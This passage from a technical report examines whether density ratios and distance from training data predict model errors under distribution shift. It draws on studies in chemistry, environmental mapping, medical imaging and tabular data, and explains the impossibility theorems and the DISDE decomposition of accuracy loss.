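|---|---|---|---|
| BACE1 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
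| Carbonic anhydrase I | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Carbonic anhydrase II | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The error falls from each range to the next higher one for all three proteins, and a second model gave the same order. In the lowest range, the model was about as inaccurate as predicting the group's average value for every molecule. Differences this large would be useful for sorting single predictions, as premise 4 requires. Under a random split, carbonic anhydrase II had a lower error below 1/3 than between 1/3 and 2/3, but the lowest range held only 8 molecules. This reversal disappeared when the range held 244.

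The ranges depend on the similarity measure. Dice and Sokal, two alternatives to Tanimoto, always rank pairs of molecules in the same order as Tanimoto, but they spread the values differently along the scale. The 33 EGFR test molecules with a Tanimoto similarity of up to 1/2 are in the bottom third of the scale under Sokal and in the middle third under Dice. A cut-off from one study therefore can't be applied to another that uses a different measure.

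In *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory*, Toney, Farnood and colleagues (2026) trained networks on seven tasks, such as predicting the energy needed to break a small organic molecule into atoms. They ranked the test molecules by distance to the nearest training molecule instead of dividing them into fixed groups. They then plotted the error when the network answered only for the closest molecules, increasing the fraction answered until it covered the whole test set. They compared four fingerprints, including a new one computed from the atoms' positions in space. When the fraction answered was small, the new fingerprint reduced the error more than the other three in five of the seven tasks. Distance in the network's own internal features did better than any fingerprint, though, and Toney and colleagues describe the value of fingerprint distance as "more modest"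 here than for estimating a property from a molecule's neighbours.

These curves understate the error of far samples, because every point on the curve includes all the closer samples. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 1 for the whole test set and 0.8 for the closer half. The squared errors must average 1 over the whole set, so the farther half has a root-mean-square error of 1.17.

### Environmental maps

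Ecologists map quantities such as tree mass by training a model on places where the quantity has been measured, then predicting it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. They usually estimate the map's error by cross-validation on the measured places. Most held-out places have a training place nearby if they are chosen at random, but the nearest one is much farther away if whole blocks of land are held out. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of the two methods on global maps. Switching from random places to blocks lowered the share of variation that the model explained from 0.46 to 0.19 for the abundance of nematodes (soil worms), and from 0.62 to 0.30 for a measure of leaf area.

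Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed in 2021 that mapmakers should mark an "area of applicability", outside which nobody should rely on the cross-validated error. The method measures how far the climate and satellite values at each place are from those in the training data. It sets a threshold by measuring the same distance for the held-out places during cross-validation. Places beyond the threshold are outside the area, because the model was never tested on places so different from its training data.

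Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this on a simulated map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, where they knew the true value everywhere. They trained a model on 28 predictors with four layouts of training locations, from randomly scattered to confined to a different region, and repeated each layout 100 times. When the training locations were in a different region, every kind of cross-validation underestimated the error of the whole map. The estimates were closer to the true error inside the area of applicability, which suggests that the model did worse outside it. This supports the threshold, but the simulation compares estimated with true error, so it doesn't show how quickly error grows with distance.

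A place far from the training samples on the ground can also have similar predictor values. If the model lacks an important predictor, the relationship between climate and biomass may still be different there. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that predictions remain difficult in such places. In this report's terms, this would be a change in the label link, which neither distance between predictor values nor w(x) can detect.

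### Images and provisional labels

Methods that adapt an image classifier to unlabelled photographs often divide the photographs by the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the most likely label. *Divide and Contrast* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts with a network trained on labelled source images and uses it to give every target image a provisional label. Images with a confidence of at least 0.95 are classed as "source-like", and the rest as "target-specific". Further training moves the network's representation of each source-like image towards the average for its class, and that of each target-specific image towards its nearest neighbours, whatever their labels.

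They call the provisional labels of the source-like images "relatively clean" and those of the others noisy. They assume in their proof that the source-like group has the lower error, citing earlier work in support, and their experiments give indirect evidence for this. On VisDA, a collection with 152,000 computer-generated source images and 55,000 real target photographs, the method reached 87.3 percent accuracy, compared with 84.1 percent using only the class averages and 84.4 percent treating every image as a separate case. Varying the threshold from 0.91 to 0.98 changed the final accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

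*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) reports the accuracy of provisional labels in experiments that trained classifiers on a labelled share of a collection of sky photographs. Provisional labels for the remaining photographs were accepted when the confidence was at least 0.95. Of the accepted labels, 94.6 percent were correct when 1 percent of the images had true labels, and 97.7 percent were correct when 40 percent did. Rejected labels were much less accurate. But all the photographs came from one collection, so there was no shift between source and target.

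Neither study tests premise 1, because confidence depends on the model's output, whereas w(x) depends only on the inputs. Photographs of vehicles that could be buses or trucks may be equally common in the source and the target. Their density ratio is then 1, but a good classifier would have low confidence in either label.

### Rankings by an estimated ratio

Researchers have ranked target samples by an estimated ratio, but usually for purposes other than measuring accuracy. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting shift, trains a domain classifier and ranks samples by its confidence that they come from the target, which gives the same order as w(x). The ranking is meant to show users typical examples of the shift, once a statistical test has found that the classifier beats chance. The detection method isn't designed to determine whether any single sample is out of place.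 Olson and colleagues ranked photographs with KLIEP, but judged the ranking by whether it found new kinds of face.

*TransCORALNet* (2023), a paper on credit assessment for firms in supply chains, comes close to comparing near and far targets. It sorts 80 supply-chain groups in the target into six sets by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each group and the source, to test whether the model still performs well as the shift grows. The divergence describes each group as a whole, so a far group may still contain many firms that resemble the source.

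KLIEP is more commonly used to weight training data. *KLIEP-based Density Ratio Estimation for Semantically Consistent Synthetic to Real Images Adaptation* (2021) uses it to find which computer-generated traffic scenes most resemble real ones. The method needs ratios only for the synthetic images, so the real images have no scores to compare with accuracy.

### What distances can show about ratios

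Most of the evidence for premise 1 therefore comes from distances, and in some cases the density ratio would have been useless. In the random split of the EGFR data, the training and test molecules come from the same distribution, so the true ratio is 1 for every molecule. A perfect estimate of w(x) would have given all 873 test molecules the same score. Yet the error for the least similar molecules was twice the overall error. The training set contained few molecules like them, so this is evidence about low source density.

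*ToxLens* is close to the opposite extreme. It put whole clusters into either the training set or the test set, so the two sets overlap little, and the true ratio would probably be very high for most test molecules. The ratio might then be little help in identifying which of them are hardest to predict, although similarity still separated the quarters on average.

Distance is better evidence about ratios when far samples are rare in the source but common in the target. This can be checked by measuring the distance from each training example to the nearest other training example. Suppose 25 percent of target samples are farther than some cut-off from the nearest training example. The far group has a ratio of 5 if only 5 percent of training examples are that far from their nearest neighbour, but a ratio of 1 if 25 percent are.

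Linnenbrink and colleagues plot both sets of distances, but use them to measure how far a whole map extends beyond its training data. When the training places are randomly scattered, the two sets nearly coincide, so the ratio is close to 1 at every distance. When the training places are clustered, long distances are much more common on the map than among those places, so the farthest parts of the map also have high ratios.

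The distance studies thus support the claim that models tend to be less accurate where training examples are sparse, which is narrower than premise 1. A high w(x) is a good sign of lower accuracy when it results from a low source density, but these studies give no reason to expect lower accuracy when it results from a high target density.

### Harder classes and noisier labels

Far samples may have a lower measured accuracy because more of them belong to classes that are harder to recognise, rather than because of their distance from the source. In the VisDA results that Zhang, Chen and colleagues list, a network without adaptation recognises 81.0 percent of plants but only 8.5 percent of trucks. If these rates were the same for close and far images, distance would have no effect within a class. But a close group of 80 percent plants and 20 percent trucks would still have an accuracy of 66.5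 percent, while a far group with the opposite mix would have an accuracy of 23 percent.

Comparing close and far samples within each class would reveal this. The AUCs in *ToxLens* avoid one version of the problem because they don't depend on how many molecules in a quarter have the toxic effect. Splits by confidence can have this problem. The sky-image classifiers accepted provisional labels at different rates for different classes, and adding these labels to the training data did not consistently improve accuracy averaged over classes.

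The cause of the errors matters less at first if the goal is to flag them. If most far images are trucks and the model is bad at trucks, flagging far images will catch many errors. But it will miss errors on trucks that look like the source images. And if the far images are later mostly plants, which the model classifies well, most of the flagged predictions will be correct.

Far samples may also have more errors in the labels used to measure accuracy. In a two-class task, a model might be right 90 percent of the time in both the close and the far group. If 2 percent of the close group's labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, measured accuracy in that group is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 88.4 percent. If 15 percent of the far group's labels are wrong, also independently, measured accuracy there is 78 percent, about ten points lower even though the model is equally accurate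 in both groups.

This could happen in chemistry, where labels come from experiments that sometimes give conflicting results. Strømme and colleagues discarded a yes-or-no label when repeated records of the same molecule contradicted each other. The check works only for molecules with more than one record, so if unusual molecules have fewer records, more of their label errors will remain. Repeating the experiments for a random sample of molecules from each quarter would show how much of the gap is due to label errors.

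## When samples far from the source are predicted correctly

A model can be right about an input with a high density ratio. Suppose accuracy in region C of the three-region example is 98 percent instead of 70, and nothing else changes. Region C might hold sharp, well-lit photographs that are rare in the source because the source cameras were old. Source accuracy is then 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 98 = 93.8 percent, and target accuracy is 0.2 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 98 = 95 percent.

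The shift now raises accuracy, but the ratios are still 1/3, 1 and 5 because they don't depend on labels or predictions. A rule that flags region C would flag half of the target inputs, and 98 percent of the flagged predictions would be correct. It would catch a fifth of the errors, while flagging a random half of the inputs would catch half of them on average.

### Differences that the model ignores

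Samples far from the source can be predicted correctly when the source and the target differ in something that affects neither the labels nor the predictions. Suppose a hospital's logo appears in the corner of 2 percent of source X-rays and 80 percent of target X-rays, and is unrelated to the rest of the image. The density ratio for an X-ray is then the ratio for its medical content multiplied by 0.80 / 0.02 = 40 if the logo is present, or by 0.20 / 0.98, about 0.2, if it is absent.

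A model that ignores the logo is equally accurate with and without it, but the logo has the largest effect on how the density ratio ranks X-rays. An X-ray with common content (a content ratio of 1/2) and a logo has a ratio of 20, while one with unusual content (a content ratio of 5) and no logo has a ratio of about 1. The rule would flag the ordinary X-ray and accept the unusual one, even with perfect estimates of w(x).

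In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) moved samples away from the source data without changing the predictions of two published neural networks that read chest X-rays. Each network summarises an image as 1,024 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes each output as a weighted sum of them. Only 11 of the outputs are active, so the features can change in 1,013 independent directions without changing any output. The team moved the features of 2,000 images in such a direction, by three different distances in each network. A statistical test detected all six changes when applied to the features but none when applied to the outputs, and the change in prediction error was negligible.

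The test compares whole samples and doesn't score single images, but density ratios would change similarly. If the features follow a bell curve along the ignored direction and all shift by two standard deviations, an image at the new centre has a density ratio of e², or about 7.

Badea and colleagues also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, blurring or rotating them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the output test in 52 percent. The extra alarms were of some use, because changes in the features were the best predictor of how much the AUC would fall, though they were no better than a constant guess at predicting how much the error in the networks' probabilities would grow. Both networks were weak on these images to begin with, and neither reached the team's minimum average AUC of 0.75.

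The same problem arises with tables of data. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied prior-fitted networks, which take a labelled table as input and predict labels for new rows without further training. They point out that tests which only compare inputs also react to harmless shifts, where the inputs change but accuracy doesn't fall. Their monitor briefly retrains the model's output layer to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while still predicting labelled source examples correctly. This is easier when the batch is unfamiliar and the model's predictions on it are uncertain. The monitor raised fewer false alarms on harmless shifts, but it can only assess whole batches, not single predictions.

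*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that a model's performance is not a good proxy for whether its input data have changed.

### Raw inputs or the model's features

One remedy is to compute the ratio on the model's features, so that differences the model doesn't use don't affect it. On raw pixels, the logo, the lighting and the camera noise all affect the ratio. A network trained to recognise diseases is unlikely to keep them in its last layers. If the network wrongly uses the logo as a sign of disease, its features will still encode the logo, and the ratio will respond to it, as it should.

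How much information about a change in appearance is lost depends on the layer. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compared the layers of an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They took 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10,000 images from a shifted collection, such as artificially blurred images or paintings, and measured how clearly the two groups formed separate clusters. The separation was clearest in the middle layers. They suggest that early layers capture textures and colours that many collections share, while the last layers concentrate on the class and lose subtle changes in appearance. A density ratio computed on a middle layer will therefore detect many changes in style that one computed on the last layer would miss.

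But the last layers can also lose differences that matter. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard score, measures how far an input's features are from the average for each class, relative to how much the features usually vary. It separated dogs from the training classes with an AUC of only 0.537, even though the network mislabels every dog because "dog" isn't one of its options.

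A density ratio computed on the same features would also miss the difference between dogs and cats. Raw inputs would preserve that difference, along with every difference in background and lighting.

### The critique of out-of-distribution detection

The dog experiment is part of a wider argument about out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Most methods use only the trained classifier and the source data. Some measure how far an input's features are from those of the training inputs, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement shows whether the input comes from another distribution, and that small improvements to the methods can't fix this.

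To find out how much information the features contain, they trained a linear domain classifier, with access to both samples, to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of other collections. On a difficult collection, its AUC was more than 5 points below perfect, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. A non-linear classifier might have done better. They also found that the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average if it used only the most informative directions in the features, but the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. A density ratio has an advantage here because the target sample can be used to find the directions that matter.

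Scores that measure the classifier's uncertainty fail for a different reason. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier can reasonably be unsure of the label even though the photograph comes from the source. The scores separated these photographs from photographs of new kinds of object with an AUC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as on source images.

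Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold set to accept 95 percent of source examples also accepted over 95 percent of examples from a different collection, SNLI. They count the accepted SNLI examples as failures of detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model's confident answers may well be correct, and it may be right to accept them.

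Training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on them. Outlier exposure trains a model to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects with a changed appearance. They conclude that developers have to choose between handling a shift and detecting it. They think many users would rather have a model handle noisy images, or images from another hospital, than detect them.

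For detection, they recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A domain classifier estimates this probability, which rises with w(x) if the other distribution is the target. In their example, both distributions are bell curves of width 1, with the source centred at 0 and the other at 2. Ranking inputs by low source density gives an AUC of about 0.86, while ranking them by the ratio gives 0.92, the best possible. An input of −2 is rare in the source but even rarer in the other distribution, so only the ratio ranks it as familiar.

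The critique therefore supports density ratios as a measure of how novel a sample is, but a model can still predict a novel sample correctly. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did poorly at detecting wrong predictions. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that researchers usually evaluate the two tasks separately, although a deployed system has to handle both.

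### Whether to flag a correct prediction

A change in the input can hide, distort or remove the visual cues that a diagnosis depends on. If ink covers most of a mole, the classifier may still give the right label, but only by coincidence. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector should flag the prediction anyway. It rejects the view, held by some researchers, that models should handle every covariate shift and detectors should look only for new classes.

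A single correct prediction can be luck, so one outcome is not enough to judge a flag. A guess between two equally likely labels is unreliable even though it is right half the time. The error rate r(x) already accounts for this, because it is the probability of an error at x. Luck can't explain 98 percent accuracy in region C, so it is no reason to flag predictions there. Labelled source examples held out from training would reveal that accuracy, provided the label link is the same in the target. Where the source has no such examples, we can't tell whether accuracy is 98 percent or 70 percent, and flagging is a reasonable precaution.

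Anthony and colleagues also show that it is hard to guess which differences won't affect a model's predictions. Ink on the skin doesn't indicate whether a mole is malignant, but their classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. Most of the 40 detection methods they tested were better at detecting ink marks and colour charts that were similar in colour to the moles. They named this the "invisible gorilla effect", after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

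For methods that use the network's internal features, the AUC was on average 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones. For methods that use its output or second-to-last layer, the average drop was 1.5 points. The size of the effect is uncertain because the feature methods' average drop was about 12 points for ink and 2 for colour charts, and just 22 photographs had red ink, the only ink colour that counted as similar. Differences between the photographs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because digitally recolouring the charts also changed how well the methods detected them.

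Anthony and colleagues suggest that the features already vary a lot with colour in the training data, and that scores such as the Mahalanobis distance give less weight to directions with high variation. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink, so how easily a detector finds an unfamiliar mark is a poor guide to how much the mark reduces accuracy.

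Detectors can also miss a shift. Gabetni and colleagues tested 14 standard detectors on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure, and on GenImage, which contains computer-generated pictures of the same classes. Most had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.59, close to chance. On a collection of paintings, sketches and other renditions, the best detector reached 0.87.

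These detectors had no sample from the target. Gabetni and colleagues' own method learns from source images and an unlabelled pool in which half the images are shifted. It reached an average AUC of 0.98 on the two small shifts. Density ratios also use unlabelled target data, so the detectors' near-chance results are not evidence against them. But these experiments tested only how well a method identifies images from the shifted collection, not whether it predicts which images a classifier would mislabel.

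### An early test of KLIEP in drug discovery

In *Understanding covariate shift in model performance*, McGaughey, Walters and Goldman (2016) applied KLIEP to a shift that is routine in drug discovery. Chemists often start a project with one family of molecules and later move to another, so a model trained on the early compounds has to make predictions about different ones. They used five in-house datasets on properties such as solubility and heart toxicity. They sorted the compounds by registration date, trained on the first 75 percent and made predictions for the rest.

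A domain classifier separated the early compounds from the later ones with high accuracy, so the distribution had shifted. McGaughey and colleagues then weighted the training compounds with KLIEP and compared logistic regression with and without the weights. The weights brought no statistically significant improvement on any of the five datasets.

They repeated the comparison on public data, with more than 7,000 measurements of how strongly compounds inhibit the enzyme beta-secretase. This time they created the shift by dividing the compounds into two clusters, which a classifier could tell apart with 90 percent accuracy. They trained on each cluster and predicted the other. Accuracy was 82.95 percent with weights and 82.73 percent without, a difference smaller than the margins on the two figures (1.6 and 1.2 points). The accuracies were this close even though KLIEP's weights varied widely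 across the training compounds.

Weighting therefore doesn't always correct a shift that is easy to detect. It changes a model mainly when the model can't fit all the training examples, so that reducing errors on some increases errors on others. Logistic regression on detailed molecular fingerprints may have fitted both kinds of compound well enough that the weights made little difference. The estimated ratios may also have been inaccurate, or too few training compounds may have resembled the new ones, in which case weighting mostly adds noise. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

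These results don't directly test flagging either. The unweighted model was right about 83 percent of the compounds in the new cluster, so flagging the whole cluster would have marked mostly correct predictions. But a model could reach that figure by always predicting the same label, if enough of the compounds had it. A test of flagging would need density ratios for the compounds in the new cluster, but McGaughey and colleagues reported ratios only for the training compounds and accuracy only overall. The weighted and unweighted models could have had the same overall accuracy even if both made most of their errors on the compounds with the highest ratios.

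## When samples close to the source are predicted wrongly

A model can be wrong about an input with an ordinary density ratio. In the three-region example, region B has a ratio of 1. When accuracy there fell from 90 to 60 percent, overall target accuracy fell from 81 to 72 percent, but no ratio changed. This could happen if the model predicts that everyone in region B has a job, which is true of 90 percent of people there in the source but only 60 percent in the target.

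A rule that flags region C now catches 15 of the 28 percentage points of error, or 54 percent of the total, down from 79 percent. This is little better than flagging a random half of the inputs. The rule accepts every prediction in region B, which now has the highest error rate, at 40 percent.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Nobody could discover this change from unlabelled data. Two worlds could have the same labelled source sample and the same target inputs, while 90 percent of the people in region B have a job in the target in the first world and 60 percent do in the second. Any procedure that uses only these data, such as KLIEP or a domain classifier, gives the same answer in both. An estimate of 81 percent for the target accuracy is correct in the first world but nine points too high in the second. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 76.5 percent, is wrong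 by 4.5 points in each. More unlabelled inputs don't help, because the worlds differ only in their target labels. Methods that estimate accuracy without target labels therefore need an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives two cases in which density-ratio weights have opposite effects, greatly improving the model's predictions in one and making them much worse in the other. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the model can only choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. The source inputs are uniformly distributed. In one version of the example, the source labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which gets only the inputs above 0.9 wrong. All the target inputs come from that last tenth, so their density ratio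 is 10.

If the target labels are still 1, the model is wrong about every target input. Training with density-ratio weights moves the threshold to 1 and makes every prediction right. If the target labels are 0, the original model is right about every target input and the weighted model is wrong about all of them. A rule that flags high ratios would flag all of the original model's predictions in both cases, even though they are all correct in the second.

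### The impossibility theorems

The label link changed in the second of those worlds. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that an unchanged label link isn't enough to guarantee that a model trained on the source can learn to predict the target. They considered three assumptions:

1. Covariate shift holds, so the label link is the same in both distributions.
2. The input distributions are similar, meaning that they give similar probabilities to every set of inputs on which two models of the chosen type could disagree.
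3. Some model of the chosen type has a low error on both the source and the target.

The first assumption and just one of the others are not enough. In either case, there are a source and a target for which every learning method can fail, no matter how many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs it receives. For each method, some labelling of the target gives it an error of at least 50 percent with probability at least one half.

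The proof for the first two assumptions places the source and target inputs alternately along a line, like the odd and even marks on a ruler. Every source input has the label 0. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each distribution, so the two count as similar. No input belongs to both, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The proof then compares two worlds, one where every target label is 1 and one where every target label is 0. The learner's data are the same in both worlds, and each prediction it makes for a target input is right in exactly one of them. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100 percent, so at least one is 50 percent or more.

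Every target input here has zero source density, so the true density ratio is infinite and could be used as a warning. An estimated ratio probably couldn't. If KLIEP's bumps were much wider than the gaps between the inputs, it would estimate a ratio of about 1 everywhere, and every target input would look familiar. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the source could give the missing inputs a tiny probability without changing the outcome. They also argue that real problems are similar, because when there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones, the same input rarely appears in both the source and target samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Treating an input as familiar because it lies near the training data requires the further assumption that nearby inputs have similar labels.

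The second and third assumptions together are sufficient. Earlier work showed that a model's source and target errors differ by at most the distance between the input distributions plus the lowest combined error that any model of the chosen type can reach. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the distance, but the combined error depends on the target labels.

The problem can remain hard even under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if some simple model predicts the target perfectly. In some settings, though, most of these samples can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled data provably help.

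### Inputs that are ambiguous in both distributions

The model can also mispredict samples close to the source when the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed. In the original example, accuracy in region B is 90 percent in both distributions. Suppose a third of the people in region B give answers that imply a 70 percent chance of having a job, while the answers of the other two thirds determine whether they have one. The model is right about 70 percent of the first group and all of the second. The first group is as hard to predict as region C, but its density ratio is 1.

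Statisticians call the lowest error any model could reach the irreducible error. It is 30 percent for this group, and only more informative inputs could reduce it. Unlike error from a label-link change, this error appears in held-out labelled source examples, so the weighted source estimate of 81 percent already includes it. The model's own probability is a better guide than the density ratio to which predictions are affected, as with the photographs that could show either a bus or a truck.

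### How DISDE splits a loss of accuracy

Cai and colleagues call their three-step method for splitting a loss of accuracy DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. The density of its shared distribution is proportional to

s(x) t(x) / [s(x) + t(x)].

The table works this out for the three regions after the change in region B.

| Region | Source share | Target share | s t / (s + t) | Shared distribution | Error with source labels | Error with target labels |
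|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0.150 | 39.1% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0.150 | 39.1% | 10% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.083 | 21.7% | 30% | 30% |

Let r_s(x) be the model's error rate at x under the source's label link, and r_t(x) its error rate under the target's. The three steps correspond to three differences, which add up to the total loss:

1. the average of r_s over the shared distribution minus its average over the source;
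2. the average of r_t − r_s over the shared distribution;
3. the average of r_t over the target minus its average over the shared distribution.

The error is 9 percent on the source. It rises to 12.4 percent on the shared inputs with source labels, to 24.1 percent on the same inputs with target labels, and to 28 percent on the target. The three terms are the successive increases of 3.4, 11.7 and 3.9 points.

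The remedy depends on which term is large. If the first is large, the target has more of the inputs that were already hard in the source, so weighting the existing training data may help. If the second is large, the model needs target labels for training or additional input variables. If the third is large, it needs labelled examples of the inputs that were rare in the source.

The terms are better for ranking the causes than for measuring them exactly. The change in region B cost nine points of target accuracy, but the second term is 11.7 points because region B has a larger share of the shared distribution than of the target. The third term fell from 6.6 points to 3.9, although nothing changed in region C, because moving from the shared inputs to the target inputs replaces some of region B's inputs, which have become harder than region C's. The terms also depend on the choice of shared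 distribution. Making it proportional to the smaller of the two densities would give 2.7, 15 and 1.3 points. Cai and colleagues found that such choices made little difference to their qualitative conclusions.

DISDE has no sample from the shared distribution, so it weights the source and target samples to approximate it. If a domain classifier is trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs, each source example gets a weight proportional to c(x), the classifier's estimate of the probability that x came from the target, and each target example gets a weight proportional to 1 − c(x). In terms of the density ratio w(x), these weights are w(x) / [1 + w(x)] and 1 / [1 + w(x)]. Neither can exceed 1, so mistaking a ratio of 99 for 9,999 changes a source weight only from 0.99 to 0.9999.

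The second and third terms need labelled target examples, but only enough to evaluate the model, not to train a new one, because DISDE estimates averages rather than the error rate at each input. The method is invalid if the source and target have no inputs in common. If they overlap only partly, a change in the label link outside the overlap counts towards the third term, so a small second term doesn't prove that the label link is the same everywhere.

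### Employment records and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on employment predictions from census data and on a network that classifies land use in satellite images. The table gives the points of accuracy lost in each step.

| Model and shift | Source to shared inputs | Label link | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
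| Employment, trained only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, people up to 25 over-represented | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, trained to make features alike | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

A change in the label link accounts for about three quarters of the fall from 70 percent accuracy in West Virginia to 61 percent in Maryland. The standard errors of the three terms are between 0.7 and 1 point, so their ranking is not in doubt. Cai and colleagues had created the change by leaving education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education was right for 70 percent of people in Maryland.

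A missing variable can change how the label depends on the inputs a model does have. Suppose a group of people give identical answers and are equally common in both states, so their density ratio is 1. In both states, 80 percent of the graduates among them and 40 percent of the others have a job. If 10 percent of the group are graduates in the source and 60 percent in the target, the share with a job is 44 percent in the source and 64 percent in the target. A model trained on the source without graduate status as an input predicts "no job" for everyone in the group, which is right 56 percent of the time in the source and 36 percent in the target.

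Once the data include education, the same shift is a covariate shift. The ratio is 6 for graduates and 4/9 for the others. A model trained on the source now predicts a job for graduates and no job for the rest, and is right 72 percent of the time in the target. (The high ratio would still be a poor reason to doubt its predictions, because it is right about 80 percent of the graduates and only 60 percent of the others.)

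In the two experiments on age, the link between features and label was the same in source and target by design, and DISDE correctly attributed almost none of the loss to a change in that link. The remedies also matched the terms to which DISDE did attribute the loss. Training on people of all ages raised target accuracy from 66 to 73 percent in the first experiment. In the second, where the source already included some older people, weighting the existing data raised it from 69 to 80 percent.

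The satellite images used for training date from before 2013, and the target images date from 2016 or later and have a different mix of world regions. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with a domain adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that make source and target images hard to tell apart. They applied DISDE to each network's features instead of the raw images. With DANN, changes in the features lowered accuracy by 1.7 points instead of 7.4, but changes in the relationship between features and land use now lowered it by 5.3 points. Target accuracy was no better than with ordinary training.

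Merging regions A and C of the original example has the same effect. The merged region's ratio is 1, but the model's error there is 8.6 percent in the source and 22.9 percent in the target, because the target has more of region C. DISDE would attribute the whole ten-point loss to a change in the link between inputs and labels, although that link never changed for the original inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, shows by counterexample that similar features and a low source error don't guarantee a low target error. It is therefore risky to compute density ratios on features that a network has learned to make alike across source and target, because most inputs will look close to the source, including those the network gets wrong.

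### How often the label link changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues used DISDE to build WhyShift, a collection of real shifts in tabular data. They found 169 source-target pairs in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. Changes in how labels depend on the inputs accounted for more than half of the loss in 87 percent of these pairs, and for more than 60 percent of the loss in 70 percent of the pairs.

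They also trained 22 kinds of model, each with 200 settings, on seven selected pairs. The last column of the table gives R², which measures how well a model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Data and shift | Points lost | Share from label link | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
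| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves because changes in the inputs dominated so few of the natural shifts. When changes in how labels depend on inputs account for most of the loss in accuracy, the models that do best on the source are often not the best on the target, so source accuracy is a weak basis for choosing between models.

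The share of shifts that are mainly label-link changes may not be 87 percent in general, because the 169 pairs all involve large losses and come from only seven settings, each of which compares one source with one or more targets. Still, the figures show that a density ratio would often miss the main cause of a large loss in this kind of data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the collection to eight datasets and 172 pairs in a 2025 revision, and label-link changes were still the most common kind.

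Liu and colleagues suggest that tables are especially prone to changes in the label link because they omit relevant variables, such as local economic conditions. A photograph or a text usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so its label link should be more stable unless the labels are very noisy. The ordinary satellite network's label-link term is almost zero, which fits this explanation.

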